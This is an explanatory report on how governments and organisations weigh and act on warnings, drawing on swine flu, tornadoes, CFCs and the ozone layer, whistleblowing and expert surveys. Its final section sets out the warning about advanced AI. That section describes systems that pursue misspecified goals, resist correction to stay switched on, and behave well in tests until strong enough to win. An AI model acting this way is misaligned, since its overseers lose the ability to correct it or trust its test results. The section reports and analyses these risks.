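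Suppose a government has a rule to restrict anything that some evidence suggests could kill a hundred people a year, and a flame retardant meets that threshold. If equally good evidence suggests that banning it would cause as many deaths in fires, the rule also counts against the ban and can't be used to justify it. If the extra fires are pure speculation, the rule supports a ban. If filters would protect people just as well as a ban, the government should choose the filters.

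Steel's approach answers the charge that the precautionary principle must forbid everything. But two governments could still reach opposite decisions by consistently applying different standards of evidence. His approach is most useful when nobody can credibly quantify the danger. When even a rough estimate is possible, the action threshold makes the trade-off easier to see.

### When the calculation may be wrong

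For some catastrophes, experts produce a probability so small that it seems to end the discussion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. The full probability is

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)**

where *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound and *¬A* means that it is flawed.

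Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed also at one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population when the paper was written, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

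An estimate of a one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. NASA's managers were far more optimistic about the space shuttle. According to Price, they claimed a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Two of the 135 flights ended in disaster, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

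Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

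After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The asbestos workers made a similar mistake when they judged the danger by the surviving pensioners at the annual party. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this bias and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

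An argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion. The revised estimate depends heavily on P(*X* | *¬A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest to estimate. If the reader of the report had put this chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would have been only two in a billion. The formula gives good reason to distrust a tiny figure, but it can't produce a reliable replacement.

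The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge unless current physics was wrong, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. All three arguments would have to fail before the machine could be dangerous. Ord and colleagues praise this approach but still want more work on the chance that the whole case was flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger.

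### Tiny chances of vast losses

Decision-makers can also take small probabilities too seriously. If claimants can make *L* as large as they like, every warning will pass the threshold. Suppose someone claims, with no evidence, that a £1 million ritual would prevent half of a £2 quadrillion catastrophe. The threshold is a probability of one in a billion, and few people could be confident that the true chance is lower. If it is lower, the claimant can multiply the loss by 1,000, which reduces the threshold to one in a trillion.

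Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. People have proposed several ways to avoid Pascal's mistake:

- **Lower the probability as the claimed loss grows.** It costs nothing to name a bigger number, so a bigger claim with no more evidence deserves less belief. This works against invented figures, but some real dangers, such as large asteroids, are also vast.
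- **Ignore probabilities below some minimum.** The difficulty is where to put it. Ignoring anything below one in 10,000 would mean ignoring a thousand separate risks of one in 100,000, although together they have about a 1% chance of causing harm. Governments also pay to assess the risk of a large asteroid impact, which has roughly a one in a billion chance of happening each year.
- **Put an upper limit on the loss.** A limit stops the arms race of zeros, but people disagree about where to set it, especially if the loss includes everyone who might live in the future.
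- **Ask for a mechanism.** Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

The last proposal seems most useful in practice. Without a mechanism, nobody can say which measure would help, so there is no reason to think *e* is above zero. Price also recommends relying on the expertise of those raising the concern and notes that the problem does not arise when the claimed probability is far from tiny.

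A decision-maker can also redo the calculation using only the part of the loss supported by good evidence. If the measure still passes, the argument for it doesn't depend on the more extreme possibilities. If it passes only with the largest imaginable loss, it is usually better to begin with research, which is cheap and can be used to look for a mechanism for the harm.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

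Acting on a false alarm can do harm as well as cost money, as it did in the American swine flu programme of 1976, one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner counted. Early that year, some recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests suggested the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. David Sencer, then director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), drafted a government memo that proposed vaccinating all Americans and asked for $134 million, according to a chronology published by the National Academies.

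About 45 million people had received the vaccine when the government halted the programme on 16 December, writes Klein, a contributor to the History channel's website. By then nobody had reported a case of swine flu outside the Fort Dix cluster. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine 'Fiasco'* reports that about 450 of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis. The CDC estimates that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 among 45 million. The two figures can't both be exact, since a few people would have developed the syndrome anyway. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the reported deaths at 25.

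A rough calculation suggests why vaccination could have seemed reasonable. Suppose a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed a million Americans, the vaccine would have saved a tenth of them, and each life was worth $1 million in the money of the time. Counting the 25 deaths and the $134 million, the programme cost $159 million and could have prevented $100 billion of harm, so it was justified if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.16%. For a mild pandemic that killed 20,000 people, the threshold would have been about 8%. The case for vaccinating everyone therefore depended heavily on the comparison with 1918.

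The officials could also have made the vaccine but stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else, as some advisers suggested. The argument against waiting was that flu might spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people, which could do irreversible harm. But vaccination did not begin until October, after months in which the virus had not reappeared, and nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would be enough to stop. Suppose officials had first put the probability of a pandemic at 10%, and a coming pandemic would have had an 80% chance of showing itself by October. Seeing no sign of one by then would have lowered the probability to about 2%. That is still high enough to justify vaccination if the pandemic would be as bad as 1918, but not if it would be mild.

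The programme also damaged trust, though it is hard to say how much. According to a CDC page, *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, people began to think something was wrong with the vaccine when the government agreed to protect manufacturers from legal claims. Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting backlash against flu vaccination and says the CDC's director lost his job. During the 2009 pandemic, health officials still felt they had to reassure people about what had happened in 1976. Hansen and Tickner add that the programme diverted resources from other potentially serious health risks.

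### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Tornado warnings offer better evidence, because the United States issues so many of them and most are false alarms. They are costly even when everyone obeys them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

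Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other factors. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. They suggest that people in those areas were less likely to respond to warnings, but they could not observe this directly, and the areas may have differed in ways they did not measure.

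In a later study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of a tornado or a warning in their county and asked what they had done. Each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm rate was associated with about 18% lower odds that someone had taken any protective action. Yet almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though the official rate was above 50% in most areas. It is puzzling that false alarms should change the behaviour of people who hardly noticed how common they were, and only 11% of the households in the sample responded.

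In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But the average county had a false-alarm rate of almost 90%, and about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. The effect of false alarms may be hard to detect where nearly everyone experiences so many.

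Some people who don't take shelter have nowhere to go. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia in January 2017. They found that the survivors had followed the threat closely, but many, especially those in mobile homes, had no safe place nearby. The researchers could not interview the people who died, who may have behaved differently.

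False alarms probably reduce people's response somewhat, but the evidence doesn't support the common belief that a few will make everyone stop listening. Failing to warn of a real event can also damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning.

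A decision-maker can include lost trust in the threshold. If a false alarm costs an extra *T* because people pay less attention to the next warning, the measure is worth taking when

**p > (C + T) / (eL + T)**

If *T* is £5 million, the threshold for fitting the filters rises from 2% to about 11%, so the water company should still fit them when the probability of harm is 16%. If *T* is £10 million, the threshold rises to 18% and the company should not fit them. The decision changes when *T* is about £8.3 million, more than eight times the price of the filters. If the company would also lose trust by missing a warning, the threshold is lower.

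How the company explains the filters can affect *T*. In experiments described in PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people put more trust in tornado warnings that gave a probability than in standard warnings, which give none. If the company tells customers there is a 16% chance of poisoning, they have less reason to feel misled when the water turns out to be clean.

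## How a warning comes to be acted on

A warning can be true, and likely enough to pass the action threshold, and still not lead to action. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes warnings that officials ignore, warnings they disbelieve and warnings they don't act on. The last group covers several different failures, so it helps to divide the path from warning to action into five stages. Each stage has stopped at least one of the warnings described above.

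| Stage | What has to happen | A failure at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The warning reaches someone who can act | The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the launch constraint on the O-rings |
| Believed | That person thinks the danger likely enough to matter | Bank analysts knew what falling house prices would do but gave a fall a very low probability |
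| Ranked | It comes ahead of other demands | NASA agreed to redesign the booster joints in 1985 but kept flying in the meantime |
| Decided | Somebody with authority chooses a measure | At Equifax, by Clarke's account, so many people shared responsibility that nobody acted |
| Carried out | People do what they decided to do, and keep doing it | Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions before 1969 |

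Suppose officials have a 90% chance of noticing a warning, then an 80% chance of believing it, a 30% chance of giving it priority, a 70% chance of choosing a measure and an 80% chance of carrying it out. The chance that all five happen is about 12%. If better evidence convinced every official who noticed the warning, the overall chance would rise only to 15%. Doubling the chance that they give it priority would instead raise the overall chance to 24%. Warners often respond to inaction by collecting more evidence, which is a waste of time if the officials already believe them.

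### What makes a warner persuasive

Christoph Meyer began his research because he kept reading, after disasters such as the Rwandan genocide, that leaders had disregarded good warnings. He wondered whether warnings could really be so plentiful and so good if everyone ignored them (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compared the US, Britain and Germany with one another and with the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It closely examined the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and included warnings from diplomats and analysts inside governments and from journalists and campaign groups outside.

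Their finding that writers overestimate the supply of clear warnings changes the remedy. Warners can do something about the problem themselves if many of the warnings were vague, late or sent to the wrong person, whereas the answer would be better leaders if leaders had ignored plenty of clear ones. Meyer and Otto likewise think other writers put too much weight on political will.

Meyer lists five traits of the most effective warners:

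- Decision-makers trust them because of earlier personal contact.
- They have a good professional reputation and a record of sound analysis and warnings.
- They understand what the decision-makers are trying to do and what worries them.
- They share the decision-makers' broad political outlook.
- They will take some professional risk to get the message across.

Only the second trait says much about whether the warning is true. A mistaken adviser who knows the minister well and shares her politics may get a better hearing than a stranger who is right. An official who knows this can make a point of reading warnings from people she would not normally listen to. Warners who lack access can go through someone who has it, such as a scientist on an official committee, or sign a joint statement. (A joint statement may help to get a warning noticed even when the extra signatures add little evidence.)

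All four conflicts happened, so the study can't show whether false warnings from well-connected people persuade officials just as easily, though they probably do.

The content of the warning matters too. Meyer advises experts to commit to estimates of the harm's likelihood, timing and size, and to offer a range of measures that officials could start today. He thinks Imperial College's coronavirus model was so influential in Britain partly because it showed how deaths might develop under different policies. One of the most successful warnings his team found described the suffering in a conflict and also pointed out that the conflict would upset evangelical Christians and might lose the government votes. Comparisons with a recent case also help. Governments acted early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001, when the lessons of Kosovo were fresh.

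Practical advice can backfire if it is politically impossible, because the warner loses credibility. But ideas of what is possible change. British officials at first considered lockdowns like those in China and Italy inconceivable, so they did not examine them in depth early on. A warner can reduce this risk by proposing a modest first step alongside the drastic measure, since the first step takes less evidence to justify.

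### The ozone warning

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. They had seemed unusually safe because they hardly react with anything, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that before 1974 nobody had realised that they could harm ozone at all. (Thomas Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also led the team that developed them.)

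Because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in a cycle:

**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

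The CFC industry replied that this was an untested theory and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Trade groups paid for a British sceptic, Richard Scorer, to tour the United States. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier, and like him, DuPont did not say what evidence it would count as credible.

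In 1974 critics could fairly object that the theory was untested, but researchers could test it without waiting for the ozone to disappear. In 1975 balloon measurements showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and became scarcer with height, as they should if sunlight was breaking them up. In 1976 James Anderson and his colleagues detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the molecule produced by the first reaction. That year the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the mechanism and estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone.

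American consumers had already begun to give up CFC sprays, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Spray cans accounted for about half of the country's CFC use and were easy to replace with pumps, roll-ons and other propellants. Uses that were harder to replace, such as refrigeration, kept growing. The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. Anyone following those figures in 1984 could reasonably have thought the danger was receding.

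In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The European Environment Agency points out that the discovery came from research done for another purpose. It therefore does little to support the case for deliberate monitoring. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

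No forecast had predicted an ozone hole. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but their original account left out the step that makes the loss so severe over Antarctica. The polar vortex, a ring of wind around the continent, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions involving the cloud particles enable chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while aircraft were still collecting the chlorine measurements over Antarctica that would establish the hole's cause.

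The protocol first froze CFC production and consumption, then required cuts of 20% and later 50% by the end of the century, with ten extra years for poorer countries. In early March 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise, and its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

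KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. These chemicals persist for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later estimate for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s.

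The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor test of the treaty, because it varies with the weather. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because the polar vortex was unusually strong that year. A better test is to compare the hole with what it would have been without the treaty. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached around 2000.

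### Why the ozone warning succeeded

People usually credit the action on CFCs to four advantages: a mechanism that scientists could test, substitutes, a small number of producers, and measures that governments could introduce in steps. Leaded petrol had versions of the first three. Scientists could have measured lead in the streets and in people's blood, alcohol also stopped engines from knocking, and only a few companies made the additive. Yet American regulators took about fifty years to act, so those three advantages can't have been enough.

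The leaded petrol and CFC cases differed most in who did the research. The makers of leaded petrol paid for most of it, whereas university and government scientists tested Molina and Rowland's theory, and the CFC industry could not stop them from publishing.

Having few producers can help or hinder action on a warning. Governments find it easier to negotiate with a handful of companies than with thousands, but a handful can also more easily organise a campaign to manufacture doubt. In the case of CFCs, it helped that the large makers expected to profit from the replacements.

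Substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and stepped it up again after 1985. So when a company says that nothing can replace its product, a decision-maker should ask how hard it has looked. Substitutes also need their own warning process. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut their use 80% by 2047.

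Of the four advantages, acting in steps is the one a decision-maker can control most. Banning spray cans cost little, so a modest probability of harm was enough to justify it. Replacing the coolant in the world's refrigerators required stronger evidence, which came later. There may be no substitute for a new technology and no way to test the mechanism of harm in advance, but a decision-maker can often start with an inexpensive measure.

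### Somebody who has to answer

The simplest way for an institution to prepare for warnings is to name one person who must answer each serious warning in writing by a set date. The answer could be to act, to reject the warning and say which claim is wrong, or to order a study and say when it will end. Meyer also wants it to be clear who is responsible for acting or not acting, and Clarke and Eddy's checklist includes widely shared responsibility as a danger sign.

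The warning should also come in a form that the person will read. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2022) describes a conflict-warning system in which analysts write one-page alerts stating the likely consequences. It would also have analysts deliver warnings to senior officials in person, at scheduled meetings and between them. With regular meetings, a junior analyst doesn't have to decide whether a worry is important enough to interrupt someone.

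Since 1971, US diplomats who disagree with a policy have been able to send a message through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and the policy planning staff must reply. In April of that year, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, used it to forward a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled him. A right to an answer gets a warning past the first stage, but it does not protect the sender or make anyone agree.

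### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a commitment that people make in advance to take a particular measure if a particular observation occurs.

In the flame retardant example, the chemist's warning had a 16% chance of being right, and adding a ban to the filters was worthwhile above 44%. Reaching that threshold takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4. Suppose the water company plans to drill a test well, with a 60% chance of finding the chemical at a certain depth if the warning is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the probability to 53%, so the government can announce beforehand that this result will lead to a ban. Finding nothing would lower the probability to about 8%, which is still above the 2% threshold for the filters, so they should stay.

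The 1976 swine flu programme had no trigger for stopping. NASA had one for the O-rings, but a single manager could waive it. A useful trigger therefore specifies a measurement, someone independent to make it and a deadline for the response. DuPont's promise to stop production specified none of these. A useful trigger also requires anyone who wants a waiver to give written reasons and get approval from someone else.

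Even well-written triggers have weaknesses. The important evidence may be something nobody thought of, as the ozone hole was. A company may also learn to stay just below the threshold. And if the harm would give no sign until it was too late, waiting for a sign only delays the decision, so it is better to require evidence of safety before going ahead.

### Real and assigned dissent

Many organisations try to avoid complacency by asking someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the group's preferred view, whatever they believe themselves. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

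Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read what she thought were other people's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. She learned that two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. In one version, the third agreed too. In the other versions, the third argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participants' own.

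The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for their existing view, while the sincere dissenter was better at getting them to consider the other side.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with. The devil's advocate's failure therefore can't be explained only by participants doubting that the person meant it. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is playing a role, and that a dissenter frees others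 to speak even if the dissenter is wrong.

Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied this bias in 201 employees and managers, whom they put into groups of three. Real disagreement among members reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Devil's advocates can still be useful despite these results. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether people reached the right decision, and her participants did not have to work with the dissenter afterward.

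If real disagreement is better, an organisation has to look for it. The chair can ask everyone to write down a probability before the meeting and invite the person with the most unusual figure to speak first. If the figures are close together, the chair can bring in an outsider who is known to disagree. People who expect punishment will write down a safe number, so Bénabou's advice to protect dissent before there is any bad news applies here too.

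### What happens to employees who speak up

Sometimes an employee can get a warning heard only by going over a manager's head or outside the organisation. Meyer gives the example of Brett Crozier, the captain of an American aircraft carrier, who lost his command in 2020 after sending too many people a blunt warning about the coronavirus on board.

After Allan McDonald told the Challenger commission about Thiokol's objections to the launch, the company demoted him. When members of Congress threatened its contracts, Thiokol reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. Roger Boisjoly was shunned by his colleagues and left the company.

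Larger samples suggest that retaliation is common. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure probably overstates the general danger of speaking up, because it covers only frauds that became public and leaves out employees whose managers listened and quietly fixed the problem.

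Laws against retaliation often give little help to employees who have been punished for a warning. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets employees of American public companies complain to the Department of Labor if an employer punishes them for reporting fraud. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some of the complaints were no doubt weak, but Moberly found that officials had also read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

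Whistleblowing seems to change what companies do. Jaron Wilde reported in 2017 that firms whose employees had blown the whistle were later less likely to misstate their accounts than similar firms. Money may also encourage people to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers. These rewards are most common in health care. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

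Most of this evidence concerns fraud, where the employer has broken the law. An engineer who thinks a legal product is dangerous may have no protection. Some new laws on AI companies are meant to narrow this gap. Rewards also suit fraud better, because a court can eventually establish what happened and how much money to recover. Paying people for predictions of disaster would encourage false alarms, unless payment depended on evidence that others could check.

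### Keeping a record

Whether or not an institution acts on a warning, it should record the warning, its estimate of how likely the harm is, the measures it considered, the reasons for its choice and a date for review. Reviewers can then judge the decision by what people knew at the time, which limits hindsight bias.

The record should include the warnings that the institution rejected. Suppose an agency rejects 100 unrelated warnings over several years, giving each a 5% chance of being true. If its estimates are right, about five should turn out to be true, and there is only about a 3% chance that ten or more will. Ten or more would therefore be a good reason to think the agency had been too dismissive. The same check on the warnings it accepted would show whether it was too easily alarmed. After enough years, the agency could also use the record to set starting odds for new warnings, which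 nobody can do now.

The assumptions behind a decision also need checking. British officials reassured the public about mad cow disease partly by saying that cows did not pass it to their calves. The European Environment Agency reports that scientists identified the disease in 1986, but research to test this claim did not begin until 1989. In the meantime, the government cited a lack of evidence for transmission, although nobody was looking for it. The research eventually showed that cows could pass the disease on.

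Even the ozone treaty contained an assumption of this kind. It exempted feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use as raw materials to make other chemicals, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), their use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes. Together, these changes make emissions nearly twenty times what they would have been if use had stayed level and 0.5% had escaped, and could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

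Governments review the science at least every four years under the protocol, so they can correct the mistake. But follow-up costs money, and they agreed to provide $695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization has also warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports. Independent air measurements have already shown that emissions of one gas, HFC-23, don't match what countries report. With fewer such measurements, it will be harder to tell whether a large ozone hole is due to the weather or to unreported emissions.

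## Weighing the warnings about advanced AI

The most serious warning about advanced AI is that companies will build systems far more capable than people, and that humanity will permanently lose control of them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies this danger, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds such systems with current methods, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

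### The warning as four claims

The warning depends on four claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people, including at research and strategy.
2. They will not be able to set those systems' aims reliably.
3. Competition between companies and countries will push them ahead before they solve that problem.
4. People will then lose control to the systems for good, and may die out.

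The second claim comes from the way developers make these systems. They train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its aims, and it can earn the rewards without having learned what they intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the result as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The fourth claim rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on and gaining resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal may therefore resist correction.

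These invented figures show how people who differ moderately on each claim can end up far apart on the whole warning.

| | Doubtful | In between | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far more capable systems | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2. Developers can't reliably set their aims | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 3. Competition outruns safety | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 4. Permanent loss of control | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| **All four** | **0.4%** | **6%** | **26%** |

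The alarmed person is at most 3.5 times as confident as the doubter about any one claim, but her combined estimate is about 65 times as high. It therefore helps to ask doubters which claim they reject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in AI about several objections. He found that 42% thought AI that outdoes the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, which disputes the first claim. He also found that 37% thought future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always switch off a system that behaved badly.

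Refuting one claim would not rule out every way the same outcome could happen. People might hand so many decisions to obedient systems that they could no longer take them back, even if developers had set the systems' aims correctly.

People who give this warning seldom say what would count against it. Evidence that more capable systems disobey less in tests, including tests they cannot recognise as tests, might count against it. Some would answer that a dangerous system would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win. If so, good behaviour in a test is equally likely from safe and dangerous systems (a likelihood ratio of 1). The same is then true of bad behaviour, so people who give this answer cannot also cite alarming test results as evidence.

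Warnings about AI include misuse by criminals, job losses and a few companies gaining too much power. These harms would come about in different ways, so they need separate estimates, but published figures often combine them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 272 experts consulted judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Someone could accept both estimates and still think extinction very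 unlikely.

### Whether it is a minority view

The American public largely shares the worry. A YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a year later 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control.

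Among experts, the answer depends on the question asked. The two largest surveys of AI researchers are *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), for the research group AI Impacts, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL). Both collected answers before much of the recent progress in AI. The table adds Field's results and four sets of answers from 2026, including one from the expert panel cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and two from press polls. Cybernews ran one of the polls, reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, and the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet ran the other, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

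| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 4,260 AI researchers, summer 2024 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field's 111 respondents | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77–78% agreed |
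| Field's 111 respondents | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | 43% agreed |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
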